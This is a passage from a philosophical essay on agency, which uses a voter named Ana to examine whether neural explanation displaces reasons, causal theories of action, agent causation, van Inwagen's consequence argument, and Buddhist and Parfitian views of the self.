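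In a postscript, Malcolm admits that he has not really proved that the two kinds of explanation are incompatible. He says that sounds stop seeming like speech to him when he imagines them as produced by neural causes, especially if a technician controls them, and he wonders whether a misleading picture is responsible. It is probably the picture of the technician that misleads him. Elsewhere, he describes a boy chasing a ball while a technician steers the boy's limbs by altering his nervous system. That boy would go wherever the technician sent him. Without a technician, if the ball rolls left, light from it changes the state of the boy's brain, and he runs left.

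### Acting on one reason and not another

Malcolm noted that some philosophers had denied that reasons are causes, because wanting something is linked to pursuing it by meaning. Donald Davidson defended the opposite view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Suppose Ana votes for a motion. She thinks it will save money, and she also wants to please the chair, who proposed it. Both reasons make sense of her vote equally well, but perhaps only the first moved her. Something else must then distinguish the reason she acted on. Davidson's answer is that she voted *because* of it, and that this "because" is causal.

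He thought reasons could cause actions even though the two are linked in meaning. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, yet whatever "the cause of the fire" refers to, perhaps a short circuit, really did cause the fire. Whether one event causes another does not depend on the words we use to describe them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Carl Ginet, Scott Sehon and Julia Tanney among the philosophers who still deny that reasons must be causes. They need another way to say which of Ana's reasons she acted on. She could have had both reasons in mind as she raised her hand and acted on only one, so a defender can't just pick the one she had in mind. Davidson's answer is also incomplete, because a reason can cause a movement in the wrong way, which is a problem for any causal theory of action.

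### Two explanations of one vote

Treating reasons as causes may not settle whether a neural explanation displaces an explanation by reasons. Daniel Dennett, in "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), used a chess-playing computer to argue that it does not. An engineer can explain the machine's move by its circuits, but its opponent will do better to treat it as wanting to protect its queen and to ask what move would be rational. The explanation by reasons does not require the explanation by circuits to be incomplete. Dennett thought mechanical explanations seem to displace rational ones partly because we usually turn to them when something has gone wrong. For example, if the computer starts making illegal moves, its opponent stops asking what it wants and asks an engineer what is wrong with it.

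Charles Taylor, whose account of purposive explanation Malcolm had used, also questioned the contrast. In *How is mechanism conceivable?* he asks whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be mechanistic. Neuroscientists may include purposes in their explanations, though Malcolm assumed they don't. Andersen's group, for instance, described neurons in monkeys by the target the animal planned to reach for.

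Some of Malcolm's contemporaries said that the two explanations are about different things, because reasons explain actions and neurons explain movements. Malcolm objected that the man's climb up the ladder is a single occurrence. That seems right, at least for Ana, whose vote consisted in her arm going up in a certain setting.

In 1989 Kim returned to Malcolm and Goldman and proposed the principle of explanatory exclusion, that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. If one detective says that a man died of poison and another that he died of a gunshot, we want to know how the two explanations are related. Perhaps the poison and the gunshot were each only part of the cause, or the poison made him shoot himself. Goldman's reply leaves a similar question open, because a lawful link between Ana's intention and her neural state does not explain why the two go together.

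This principle adds to Kim's argument about causes because it also applies to people who avoid that argument by saying that reasons explain without causing. They still have to say how Ana's reasons and her neurons can both explain why her arm rose. If her neural activity realizes her judgment, the two explanations are not independent, so the principle allows both. Kim thought that identity accounted for this connection most clearly, but realization may be enough, provided that we can say why this neural activity amounts to this judgment.

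### Whether it matters what she thought

Ana judges that the motion will save money, and neural activity carries the content of that judgment. If only the neural activity moves her arm, the content plays no part in the movement, just as the meaning of a singer's words plays no part when her voice breaks a glass. Fred Dretske compared the problem to a vending machine, which accepts a coin because of its size, shape and weight, not its value.

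In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that the content of an internal state explains how that state came to control movement. When an animal learns, an internal state that indicates food may come to trigger approach *because* it indicates food. Ana's brain similarly learned to connect some states with raising her arm because of what they indicated, such as a chair calling for votes. On this account, meaning plays a real part in how those connections formed. Critics answer that the connections now in her brain would move her arm in the same way however they had formed.

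Another answer is to ask what would have happened if the content had been different. Ana would have kept her hand down if she had thought the motion would waste money, so content passes the difference-making test, as her intention did. A coin's value mostly fails the test, because the machine would accept a worthless disc of the right size and weight.

Hilary Putnam's work in the 1970s raises a complication. He imagined a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different substance. Someone there who matched Ana closely enough would move in the same way, but her thoughts would be about the other liquid. In a vote on the water supply, her arm would rise just as Ana's does, but she would be voting on the supply of a different liquid. Which liquid each is thinking about therefore affects which action she performs, but not how her arm moves.

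Lewis's question about grounds has a similar answer. Suppose that just before the vote the treasurer points out that the estimate of savings counted the same sum twice. If Ana sees that there is no saving and keeps her hand down, the quality of the ground has affected what she does. If she would have voted for the motion whatever the treasurer said, the estimate was probably not her reason, even if she cites it afterwards. Her neurons need not break a physical law for any of this to happen, since they can carry what the treasurer says just as they carried the estimate.

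## Whether the agent drops out of a physical account of action

Suppose Ana's judgment about the savings causes her hand to go up. Some philosophers would still object that the agent has disappeared, because Ana might be only the place where the judgment, the intention and the movement occur.

### Only what happens

Nagel gave the best-known version of this complaint in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asks what becomes of an action when we look at it objectively, which means stepping back from our own view of the world to form a picture that includes us and that view. We then see neural impulses, chemical reactions, and the movements of bones and muscles. Adding sensations, perceptions and feelings does not give us an action, he thinks, because "there is only what happens". The problem is wider than free will, since it arises even for the activity of a spider.

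Nagel's solution is to treat action as a basic "psychophysical" category. He holds that we cannot define acting in physical terms or in terms of other mental states, such as beliefs and desires. He does not infer that nobody acts. In an earlier set of lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), he had argued that some parts of reality are better understood from a less detached standpoint, so a thing's absence from the detached picture need not count against its being real.

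Nagel's argument moves quickly from the fact that a physical account doesn't use the word "action" to the conclusion that it describes no actions. If a movement counts as an action because of how it came about, as a burn counts as a sunburn because the sun caused it, the account may describe someone doing something without ever mentioning doing. Nagel is right only if no facts about a movement's origin could make it an action.

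### The climber who lets go

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, the causal theory of action is roughly the view that something is an intentional action done for reasons if the right mental states cause it in the right way. These are states that make sense of the action from the agent's point of view, such as Ana's wish to save money and her belief that the motion would do so. A spasm is not an action on this view because no such states cause it.

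The words "in the right way" are there because of cases like one Davidson described in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They caused the movement, and they would have been his reasons for letting go if he had done it intentionally, but he did not. Adding an intention to the list of causes does not solve the problem, because he might decide to let go in a minute's time and be so unnerved by the decision that his grip loosens at once.

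Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1978 that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening, and other philosophers have proposed related tests. If the rope had caught on his glove, a climber letting go on purpose would have shaken it free, but the unnerved climber's fingers would just have opened. If someone had been leaning on Ana's right arm, she would have raised her left. This test separates the vote from the spasm and from the trembling that stage fright might cause.

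Requiring the movement to adjust to what the agent is trying to do does not cover every case. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, imagines a neuroscientist who intervenes between a man's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. If the neuroscientist makes the arm do whatever the man is trying to do, the movement meets this requirement, but the neuroscientist may be the one who raises the arm. Hornsby thinks the right kind of causal connection is the kind present when a person exercises her capacity to raise her arm at will. She admits that this is circular but finds it instructive. Davidson despaired of finding a definition that was not circular.

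Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, takes the long failure to explain "the right way" as a sign that something is deeply wrong with the causal theory. But philosophers have had the same trouble with seeing. A clock can cause someone to have an experience of a clock without that person seeing it, and nobody has managed to list exactly the ways this can happen. We do not conclude that nobody sees anything on a physical account of vision. Ana needs a difference between her vote and a spasm, and there can be one even if nobody can define it without exceptions.

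Steward also complains that the theory is too narrow. People pace, jiggle their feet and twiddle their pens without anything we would ordinarily call a desire to do so. Animals act too, and it is often clearer that a cat is doing something than that it has beliefs and intentions. A causal theorist can reply that the theory describes intentional action, and that there are also simpler kinds of agency. This is reasonable, but then the theory does not fully answer Nagel, who was also asking about spiders.

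### When the resentment speaks

Velleman (1992) argues in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* that the agent can be missing even when the right mental states cause the behaviour. In one of his cases, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him to increasingly sharp replies, and they part in anger. Later he realizes that old grievances had produced in him, without his noticing, a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharp. Although his own desires and resolution caused what he said, he may still feel that his resentment was speaking rather than him.

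Another case is the addict who takes a drug while wishing he could resist. He acts on his desire for the drug and his belief about how to get it, but Frankfurt called such a person a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. Frankfurt proposed that an agent takes part fully when he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. Gary Watson objected that a person can feel just as detached from this second desire. Watson proposed instead that an agent takes part through his values, and Velleman makes the same objection to that proposal.

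Velleman therefore looks for a motive that nobody can step back from, and proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When Ana asks herself whether to give in to her wish to please the chair, she is looking for reasons, and this desire drives her to look. If she asked whether to be guided by that desire, she would again be looking for reasons, so it would still be motivating her. Velleman thinks that it adds its force to whichever of her other motives provides the better reason. Since we ordinarily say that the agent does this, he concludes that the desire plays the agent's role and that no special kind of causation is necessary.

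The usual objection is that a desire cannot be Ana. As Alfred Mele points out, agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. Hornsby objects that a state playing the agent's role brings "too little too late". It is too little because agents are whole human beings, and too late because Ana was already involved when she listened to the debate and weighed the estimate. Velleman can answer that he meant only that Ana's deliberating consists partly in what the desire does, not that the desire itself deliberates. That meets Mele's point, but it makes Velleman's proposal a theory of how people govern themselves, and it does not show that the agent was ever missing.

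Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, finds another difficulty. Velleman sometimes seems to mean a desire to act for *some* reason and sometimes a desire to act for the *best* reason. Plausibly, nobody could lose the desire to act for some reason and remain an agent, but that desire does not help decide between two motives that both supply reasons. The desire to act for the best reason could decide between them, but people can lose it and still act.

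Velleman's cases also seem to show less than he needs. The addict goes to his dealer, haggles and pays, unlike a man whose arm jerks in a spasm. Mele thinks the addict takes part in what he does, but defectively. Hornsby adds that there is nothing defective about someone who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper on the way to her bus, even though she expresses no deep values and hardly deliberates. If the causal theory covers her and the addict, the agent has not dropped out of it, but the theory may still lack an account of self-control.

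### Ana as the cause

Agent-causal theorists think we should stop looking for the agent among her mental states. On their view, Ana herself causes her arm to rise, and this does not just mean that events inside her cause it. Alvarez and Hyman explicitly defend this second point in *Agents and Their Actions*. They also deny that agents cause their actions, because they think an action is an agent's causing something else, such as the movement of an arm.

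Part of this view's appeal comes from a form of the exclusion principle. In *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, Himmelreich gives the example of someone reaching for a cup. The cup is now in his hand because he reached for it, because he wanted it, and because neurons fired in his motor cortex. The first explanation conflicts with the others only if an agent and an event cannot both cause the same thing. Richard Taylor argued in 1966 that because he makes things happen, his intentions are not the real cause. Nagel and Velleman start instead from nerves and muscles, and worry that these leave nothing for the agent to do. Alvin Goldman rejected the assumption that agents and events exclude each other as causes in 1970, and held that both the agent and his wants are causes.

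Goldman's answer seems right. A bomb destroyed the bridge, and so did its explosion, but nobody counts these as two causes of the damage. Someone who accepts that Ana's intention and her neurons are not competing causes has no obvious reason to think that Ana and her intention are.

O'Connor wants more than this, and credits people with a power to bring about their own intentions. On his theory, no earlier event causes Ana to form the intention to vote, not even her coming to have reasons, though her reasons make some intentions more likely than others. In 1952 C. D. Broad raised a difficulty for any such view. An event happens at a particular time, and if its whole cause is a person who was there all evening, nothing in the cause explains why it happened then. O'Connor can reply that the chair's call for votes changed which intentions were likely. But then events explain much of what happened,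 and it is less clear what Ana's causing her intention adds to them.

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) and the article on moral responsibility, Steward avoids some of the mystery by insisting that agents are animals, made of ordinary physical stuff. They are distinguished by a two-way power, the power to make a movement or not to make it. When an animal acts, it settles something that nothing had settled before. A bored cat may be unable to resist stalking a mouse, but it can still go one way round or the other, pause, or crouch a little sooner. So for Steward, determinism would rule out all action, not only free action.

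She therefore has to explain how a whole animal can affect its own neurons, and she starts from coincidence. When she types a paragraph, eight fingers must reach the right keys at the right times while she stays upright, watches the screen and thinks about what to say. Earlier conditions in the brain explain each of these processes, but not why they all occur together, because the earlier conditions look just as coincidental. She thinks we have to look to the higher level to explain why they coincide.

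This is a good reason to mention the animal in the explanation, but a weaker reason to give it a two-way power. A Jacquard loom raises hundreds of threads in the right order because of how someone punched its cards, so the co-ordination is no accident, yet the loom could not have done anything else. Steward's view also makes agency depend on an open question in physics. She replies that determinism is a claim about every kind of fact, including facts about stock markets and speeches, and that physicists cannot establish it without the further metaphysical claim that physics fixes all the other facts. She does accept that they might one day show that the universe is deterministic. Her theory would then imply that nobody had ever raised a hand, which most people would find very odd, and she says she would withdraw it.

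### How acting feels

Agent-causal theories seem to match what acting is like. Horgan, in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, asks the reader to hold up a hand and close it into a fist. It feels as though one is oneself the source of the movement and could have refrained. It does not feel like wishing that the hand would rise and then finding, luckily, that it does, or like watching the wish make the hand rise, as one might watch an avalanche uproot a tree.

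Horgan says that people sometimes feel a mental state moving their bodies, as when a sudden pain makes them wince or irritation makes an eyelid twitch. These movements do not feel like actions. So the causal theory, which philosophers usually offer as a defence of agency, might seem to imply that the experience of acting is an illusion. If Ana's mental states cause her arm to rise, but she experiences *herself* as causing it, her experience may be wrong.

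Horgan thinks Ana can fail to experience her movement as an effect of her mental states without experiencing it as not being such an effect. He cannot tell by introspection whether his own experience rules out physical or mental causes. He also explains why we experience an event either as our own doing or as caused by other states or events, but not both. A bear benefits from registering that picking berries is up to it and that a boulder rolling down the mountain is not, so it needs experiences that mark the difference vividly. It would gain nothing from experiences that were accurate only if it were an uncaused cause.

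This last step is only suggestive, because an experience's usefulness does not settle exactly what it represents, and a feeling of being the source might be useful and still exaggerate. Even without this step, the wince and the twitch are poor models for the vote. Ana cannot stop a wince by thinking again, but she could have stopped her arm halfway if the treasurer had spoken up. The causal theorist can say that her experience correctly represents this kind of control.

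### A system that governs itself

Jenann Ismael, in *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), describes control of this kind without adding agent causation to physics. She contrasts self-organising systems with self-governing ones. In a self-organising flock of starlings, each bird responds to its neighbours, and the birds may turn together although none of them is steering and the flock has no view of where it is going. A self-governing system collects information from its parts, forms a single view of its situation and uses that view to direct the parts.

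Ana's meeting is a fair illustration. If thirty people drifted out of a stuffy room one by one, the room would empty though nobody had decided to empty it. When they hear reports, debate a motion and vote, the result directs what they do next, and it makes sense to say that the meeting decided. Ana's brain does something similar when it brings together what she has heard, remembers and cares about, and the outcome controls her arm. The climber's frightening thought affects his hands without going through any such process. In Velleman's quarrel, the grievance influenced what the man said before he could weigh it against the friendship.

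Nagel could still object that this describes organised happenings. It does, but Ismael has said how they are organised, and her account distinguishes the cases that a theory of action ought to distinguish. She also does not need to find one mental state to stand in for Ana, because the whole system does the governing. Someone who still feels that nobody is acting needs to say what would be different if somebody were.

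### No choice about the atoms

People who accept all this may still feel that Ana has no control, because she has none over her atoms. Their argument runs:

1. Ana has no choice about what her atoms do.
2. Necessarily, if her atoms and their surroundings do exactly what they do, she raises her hand.
3. So she has no choice about whether she raises her hand.

Peter van Inwagen used similar reasoning about determinism in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), with the remote past and the laws of nature in place of the atoms. He wrote Np for "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p", and relied on two rules:

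- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Beta sounds right. If nobody has any choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has any choice about whether life on Earth ends if it does, then nobody has any choice about whether life on Earth ends.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample in 1996. Suppose Ana had a coin in her pocket. She could have tossed it but did not, and nobody else could have touched it. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. Ana had no choice about p and no choice about q, because she could have tossed the coin but could not have controlled how it landed. But she had a choice about whether p and q were both true, because a toss would have made one of them false (ignoring the chance that the coin lands on its edge).

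The rules give the opposite answer:

1. p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a truth of logic, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it.
2. From this and Np, Beta gives N(q → (p ∧ q)).
3. From this and Nq, Beta gives N(p ∧ q), which is false.

It is hard to see how anyone could have a choice about a truth of logic, so the faulty rule is Beta. Van Inwagen later conceded that it was invalid as he had stated it.

This does not defeat the argument about Ana's atoms, which needs only a weaker rule that Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield defended in 1998. Their rule lets us infer Nq from Np and □(p → q). The coin is not a counterexample to it, because neither p nor q alone entails that both are true. The justification for the rule is that if p cannot be true without q, then anyone who could have made sure that q was false could also have made sure that p was false. Given a physicalist's view of how actions depend on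 atoms, the second premise is hard to deny, so the argument's success depends on the first.

But by the same rule, if Ana did have a choice about her hand, she had a choice about what her atoms did. So we need a reason to accept the first premise that does not assume she had no choice about her hand.

Ana can choose whether to toss the coin, though she cannot choose heads. Similarly, by keeping her hand in her lap she could have prevented every arrangement of ions that would lift her arm, though she could not choose among them. So the first premise does not follow from the fact that she knows nothing about her atoms and could not send a particular calcium ion to the left. That premise concerns one exact description of what her atoms did, and a very small change in what she did would have made the description false.

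Another possible reason is that atoms obey laws, but they would have obeyed the same laws if she had abstained. One reply is van Inwagen's original argument that the laws and the state of the world in 1900 had already settled that she would not abstain. This argument is much stronger, since she has no choice about 1900, but it requires determinism, which the argument about atoms was supposed to do without. Its conclusion also concerns her freedom rather than whether she acted. Unless Steward is right about two-way powers, a person can do something that she could not have avoided doing.

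The remaining reason is a picture of action that David Hume described in 1748. He wrote that, according to anatomists, before we move a limb we move muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", the fluid then thought to run through the nerves. He concluded that we have no power to move our limbs, only a power to move these spirits, about which we know nothing. On this picture, Ana would have to act on her neurons before she could raise her hand, and she has no idea how to do that.

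The reply is that she moves her atoms *by* raising her hand. This is easy to accept for atoms outside her. Hist-Analytic's *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency* observes that someone who moves an arm also moves molecules of air, without needing to aim at them. She moves the atoms in her arm in the same way, by raising it. The easiest way for a neurologist to activate a certain patch of her motor cortex is to ask her to raise her hand.

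The motor cortex is a harder case than the air, because its neurons fire before the arm moves. But the firing is the beginning of Ana's raising her hand, not an effect of it, just as lifting one foot is the beginning of walking across a room. She can therefore make the neurons fire by raising her hand without affecting the past. So we need not accept, as Georg Henrik von Wright did in 1971, that people who raise their arms thereby bring about earlier events in their brains.

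This reply assumes, rather than proves, that Ana raises her hand, and a sceptic will object to that. But the reply is only meant to explain how she could have a choice about her atoms without knowing anything about them, which the first premise rules out.

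## Whether there is a self to do the acting

Ana can move her atoms by raising her hand only if there is an Ana to raise it. Crick's heckler felt sure that he was in there somewhere, but a list of what is in Ana's head has no item on it that is her. People who conclude that there is no self may mean any of three things:

1. There is no soul, meaning an immaterial thing that has Ana's thoughts and makes her decisions.
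2. The self is a construction. Ana exists, but her existence consists in certain parts being related in certain ways, as a club's existence consists in people meeting under its rules.
3. There is no self at all, and so nobody raises the hand.

Physicalism implies the first claim and very nearly implies the second. To avoid the second, a physicalist would have to say that Ana is a physical thing without parts. Roderick Chisholm once suggested that a person might be a particle somewhere in the brain, but nobody has evidence of such a particle. The third claim needs an extra premise, either that nothing with parts exists or that nothing counts as a self unless it is more than its parts. Merricks defends something close to the former, but he exempts people.

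Dualists can accept the second claim too. They might think that experiences are non-physical events and still deny that these events belong to a soul.

### Hume's bundle and the king's chariot

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume wrote that when he looked for himself, he always came upon some particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred: "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception". He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions. Chisholm objected that Hume had also found whatever was doing the looking. A simpler reply is that Hume was looking in the wrong place. If Ana is a whole human being, she should not expect to find herself among her feelings, just as someone who inspects every room of a house should not expect to find the house among the furniture.

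Hume also limited his description of the bundle to personal identity as it concerns thought and imagination. As Korsgaard points out in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, he distinguished this from personal identity as it concerns the passions and our concern for ourselves, which has more to do with acting. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he compares the soul to a republic, whose members govern one another and are replaced over time while the republic goes on. A republic can declare war without a further citizen who is the republic. On this picture, Ana needs no inner owner to vote, only perceptions and motives that influence one another and her arm in an orderly way.

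A much older Buddhist dialogue, *The Questions of King Milinda*, raises the question of agency directly. In it, a Greek king of Bactria, in Central Asia, questions a monk called Nāgasena. In T. W. Rhys Davids's 1890 translation, reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?*, Nāgasena says that his name is only a term in common use and stands for no permanent individual. The king asks who, in that case, meditates, tells lies or kills, and says that if a man killed Nāgasena, there would be no murder. He then asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his bones, his brain, his sensations, all of these combined, or something apart from them, and the monk answers no each time.

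Nāgasena asks the king how he travelled there, and the king says he came by chariot. Nāgasena then asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, all the parts, or something apart from them. The king says no to each, and Nāgasena accuses him of lying about his journey. The king protests that people use the word "chariot" because the thing has all these parts, and Nāgasena says that people use the name "Nāgasena" for the same reason.

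The king gave up too much when he denied that the chariot was all its parts combined. Wheels and poles make a chariot only when they are put together properly, as they were in the one that had just carried him there. The dialogue therefore supports the second claim better than the third. Anālayo (2021), in *The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha*, gives a historical reason to read it this way. He compares the Pāli text, which Rhys Davids translated, with a Chinese version that seems to preserve an earlier form. In the Chinese, Nāgasena never says that there is no person, and the king never asks who acts. Nāgasena concludes only that assembled parts make a person as assembled wood makes a chariot. Anālayo thinks that someone later expanded the Pāli text, turning a point about what persons consist of into a denial that they exist.

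Comparing Ana to a chariot explains how she can exist without being an extra item in addition to her parts. It does not explain how she can act, because a chariot has organized parts too, yet it goes wherever the driver steers it.

### From Ana to Greta Garbo

Derek Parfit gives the best-known modern defence of the second claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He defends reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence consists only in a body, a brain and connected mental events. He thinks most people believe something else without realizing it, and he uses imaginary cases to bring that belief out.

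In one thought experiment, a traveller presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell. The record takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a machine there builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button and has the cut the traveller got shaving that morning. Some people think the traveller has reached Mars, and others think he has died and someone just like him has begun to live.

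In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit continues the story with a newer scanner, which leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart. The traveller has a few days to live and can talk to his copy on a screen. It now seems clear that the copy is someone else, since the copy feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself.

Parfit next considers ranges of cases. In one, a surgeon flips switches that replace a person's memories and character, a few at a time, with Napoleon's. Because the brain survives, we might say that the same person is there throughout. In another, scientists replace some percentage of a person's cells with exact duplicates. Because memory and character survive, we might again say that it is the same person throughout. Parfit's "combined spectrum" removes both excuses. Suppose that scientists have a record of every cell in the film star Greta Garbo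 at the age of thirty, and that they replace some of Ana's cells with cells like Garbo's. If they replace a few, Ana loses some memories, seems to remember a film set and starts to enjoy acting. If they replace most, the woman who wakes up is nearly all Garbo, with a few of Ana's habits. At the far end they destroy Ana's body and build a copy of Garbo from new matter. Parfit's argument is then:

1. At the near end, where the scientists do nothing, the resulting person is Ana.
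2. At the far end, she is not.
3. If there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether she is Ana, there are two neighbouring cases in which Ana survives one and not the other.
4. Those two cases differ only by a few cells and a slight change of memory or character, which is too little to make the difference between life and death.
5. So in some cases there is no yes-or-no answer.

Someone who believed in souls could resist the fourth step, because a soul might leave at a precise point. Parfit grants that there could have been evidence for souls. If brain damage had always left people's minds either untouched or wholly replaced, we might have suspected that something indivisible carried the mind. In fact, damage changes people by degrees. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, resist the fourth step without treating persons as special, because they think that even "heap" has an exact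 boundary that nobody can discover.

Parfit says that in the middle cases, whether the woman is Ana is an empty question. We can know which cells and memories remain, and there is nothing more to find out. If Ana's society had stopped meeting and some members had later started one with the same name and rules, we could know everything that happened without deciding whether it was the same society.

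The argument makes persons like societies, but persons still exist. Some people are plainly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Similarly, nobody replaced Ana's cells with Garbo's between the debate and the vote, so the same woman plainly weighed the motion and raised her hand.

### Whether anything was lost

Parfit found his conclusion liberating. When he had thought of his continued existence as a deep further fact, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year towards darkness. Once he changed his mind, the walls disappeared. He felt closer to other people and less troubled by death, which now meant only that no later experiences would be connected to his present ones in certain direct ways. He was describing his own feelings and expected that others might react differently. He also admitted that some doubts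 would probably remain, just as a person at the top of a skyscraper can feel afraid while knowing he is safe.

The same view can sound bleak. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit (1987) says that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a replica. He means that ordinary survival never included the special further fact we may have wanted to link us to tomorrow. He also imagines surgeons putting each half of someone's brain into a different body. Both resulting people would remember the original life, but one person cannot be identical to two. Since having two such successors is hardly as bad as having none, he concludes that what matters is psychological connection, not identity.

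In "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" (1997), Mark Johnston agrees that there is no soul or other further fact but denies that we ever relied on one. People cared about their own futures, their friends and their children before anyone had a theory of personal identity, and those who stop believing in souls generally go on caring. A mistaken theory about why a practice makes sense discredits the practice only if the practice depended on the theory. Johnston allows that someone about to divide could reasonably extend her self-concern to both successors, but he does not think such a strange case shows what should matter in ordinary life.

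Johnston also attacks an inference he finds in Parfit, that if identity just consists in certain other facts, then only those facts can matter. By the same reasoning, a physicalist would have to say that pain does not matter, because being in pain just consists in particles moving and the movement of particles does not matter in itself. Johnston thinks we should reason in the other direction, so that the particles matter because of what they make up. Parfit could answer that "she is in pain" is not just another way of talking about particles, whereas "it is the same club" may be just another way of talking about meetings. That would save his inference from the absurd conclusion about pain, but he would then have to show that ordinary personal identity is like the club, and the combined spectrum shows this only for the middle cases.

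Johnston's point also applies to action. Someone who stopped believing that her soul lifted her arm when she voted would have no reason to think she had never voted. On his view, agency needs only human beings who deliberate, make plans and answer to one another, as they always have. His point is less convincing for hopes that depend on a soul, such as the hope of living on after the body dies.

### Who votes if persons are constructions

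In the eighteenth century Georg Lichtenberg suggested that Descartes should have said "thinking is going on" instead of "I think". Similarly, someone could say that voting is going on at the meeting. Bernard Williams objected that we then need some way to say which thoughts belong together, and that the natural way is to name a thinker. Parfit replied that we can pick out a life by the body it depends on. In the life that depends on this body, a judgment about savings led to an intention, which led to a raised arm.

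Ana could exist even though this description does not mention her. Parfit himself explains why with the planet Venus, also called the Evening Star. A complete list of everything in the sky could include Venus without a separate entry for the Evening Star. Likewise, if Ana's existence just is the existence of this body and these connected events, a description of them already includes her, and she raised her hand. Parfit is less clear in 1987, when he says that persons exist only in a "language-dependent way" and approvingly quotes a Buddhist text according to which actions exist but the person who acts does not. The comparison with Venus is the better guide, because the organized life we call Ana would exist even if we had no name for it.

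Mark Siderits has reconstructed a different answer from the Abhidharma, a tradition of early Buddhist philosophy that separates two kinds of truth. Hidalgo, in *A Dilemma for Buddhist Reductionism*, explains them as follows:

- A statement is ultimately true if it corresponds to the facts and does not assume the existence of anything that is not ultimately real, which rules out everything with parts.
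- A statement is conventionally true if accepting it reliably leads to successful practice.

Ultimately, there are only brief, partless events that cause one another, and none of them is Ana. Conventionally, Ana votes and is responsible for her vote. This convention is justified because it reduces suffering. For example, a child who learns to think of next year's toothache as her own will brush her teeth, and there will be less pain in the world.

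Siderits (2008) calls the resulting position paleo-compatibilism. "We are free" and "the elements that make us up are causally determined" are true in different ways, and they seem to conflict only when people mix the vocabulary of persons with the vocabulary of their parts. Repetti (2012), in *Buddhist Reductionism and Free Will*, notes that Siderits presents the view as worth exploring but does not assert it. On this view, agency requires only a causal series organized in a way that makes it useful to treat the series as one person. Usually, this includes the series learning to treat itself as one.

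Repetti doubts that conventional truth has enough authority. "It is wrong to John" and "it is right to Jane" can both be true, but someone who asks whether the thing is wrong still has no answer. In the same way, someone who fears that Ana never decides anything will not be reassured to hear that she decides conventionally, if this means that "Ana decides" is useful but strictly false.

Hidalgo argues that even the usefulness of the convention that persons exist is in doubt. We should keep the convention only if there is a reason to reduce suffering. If reasons consist of desires and beliefs, they have parts, so they are as unreal as Ana. Nothing then supports the convention, and the view amounts to the claim that there are no persons. If reasons have no parts, they must be basic normative properties, which fit poorly with the Buddhist principle that only things with causal powers are ultimately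 real.

A defender could reply that conventions can have real effects. Raising a hand counts as a vote only by convention, yet the motion really passes. This is a good reply for anyone who thinks that meetings and people exist, but the Buddhist reductionist has ruled out everything with parts. The main argument for ruling them out is that a whole cannot be identical to its parts, since it is one and they are many, and cannot be distinct from them, since it gets all its causal powers from them. The second half is weak, because a chariot can get all its powers from its wheels and axle and still be distinct from them, as long as a whole and its parts can both cause the same effect. Without the ban on composite things, Siderits's view loses its second-class kind of truth, and "Ana voted" can be true in the same way as "an electron moved".

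### One body and one life to lead

Christine Korsgaard grants Parfit's metaphysics for the sake of argument but replies that Ana must still be one agent, for practical reasons. She first asks what makes Ana one person at a single moment. As the chair calls for votes, Ana is tired and thirsty, thinks the motion is good and would like to please a friend who opposes it.

Part of the answer is that Ana has only one body to act with. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and one patient afterwards reached out to embrace his wife with one hand while pushing her away with the other. If each half of Ana's brain controlled her limbs independently, one hand might go up while the other pulled it down, and neither movement would succeed. Her conflicting motives have to be resolved somehow because her body can't act on them all at once.

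The rest of the answer comes from the experience of choosing. Ana deliberates as if something over and above her desires picked which one to act on, rather than waiting to see which desire wins. To do this, she must treat some principle or way of choosing as her own. Korsgaard stresses the "as if" because having to choose does not require a separately existing chooser.

Korsgaard extends this unity over time by appealing to what people choose. Careers, friendships and campaigns take years, and nobody can pursue one without treating her later self as a partner in it. So Korsgaard reverses the usual order of explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit compared persons to nations, but she prefers to compare them to states, which form when people adopt a way of settling conflicts and acting together. Agents can therefore be different sizes, and Ana's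 meeting counts as one. Korsgaard also thinks it matters who starts a change. If Ana trains herself out of her cowardice, or even chooses an operation to remove it, she remains herself, whereas a surgeon who altered her character against her will might threaten her identity.

An obvious objection is that having to regard yourself as a single agent does not make you one. Pomona College's class notes *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999) raise the similar question of whether Korsgaard's practical conclusions presuppose a theoretical one. Korsgaard answers with Kant's distinction between two standpoints. We can look at our actions to explain and predict them, or to choose and justify them, and from the second standpoint we have to see ourselves as their authors. People who call this authorship an illusion assume that the explanatory standpoint overrides the other, which is the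 point in dispute.

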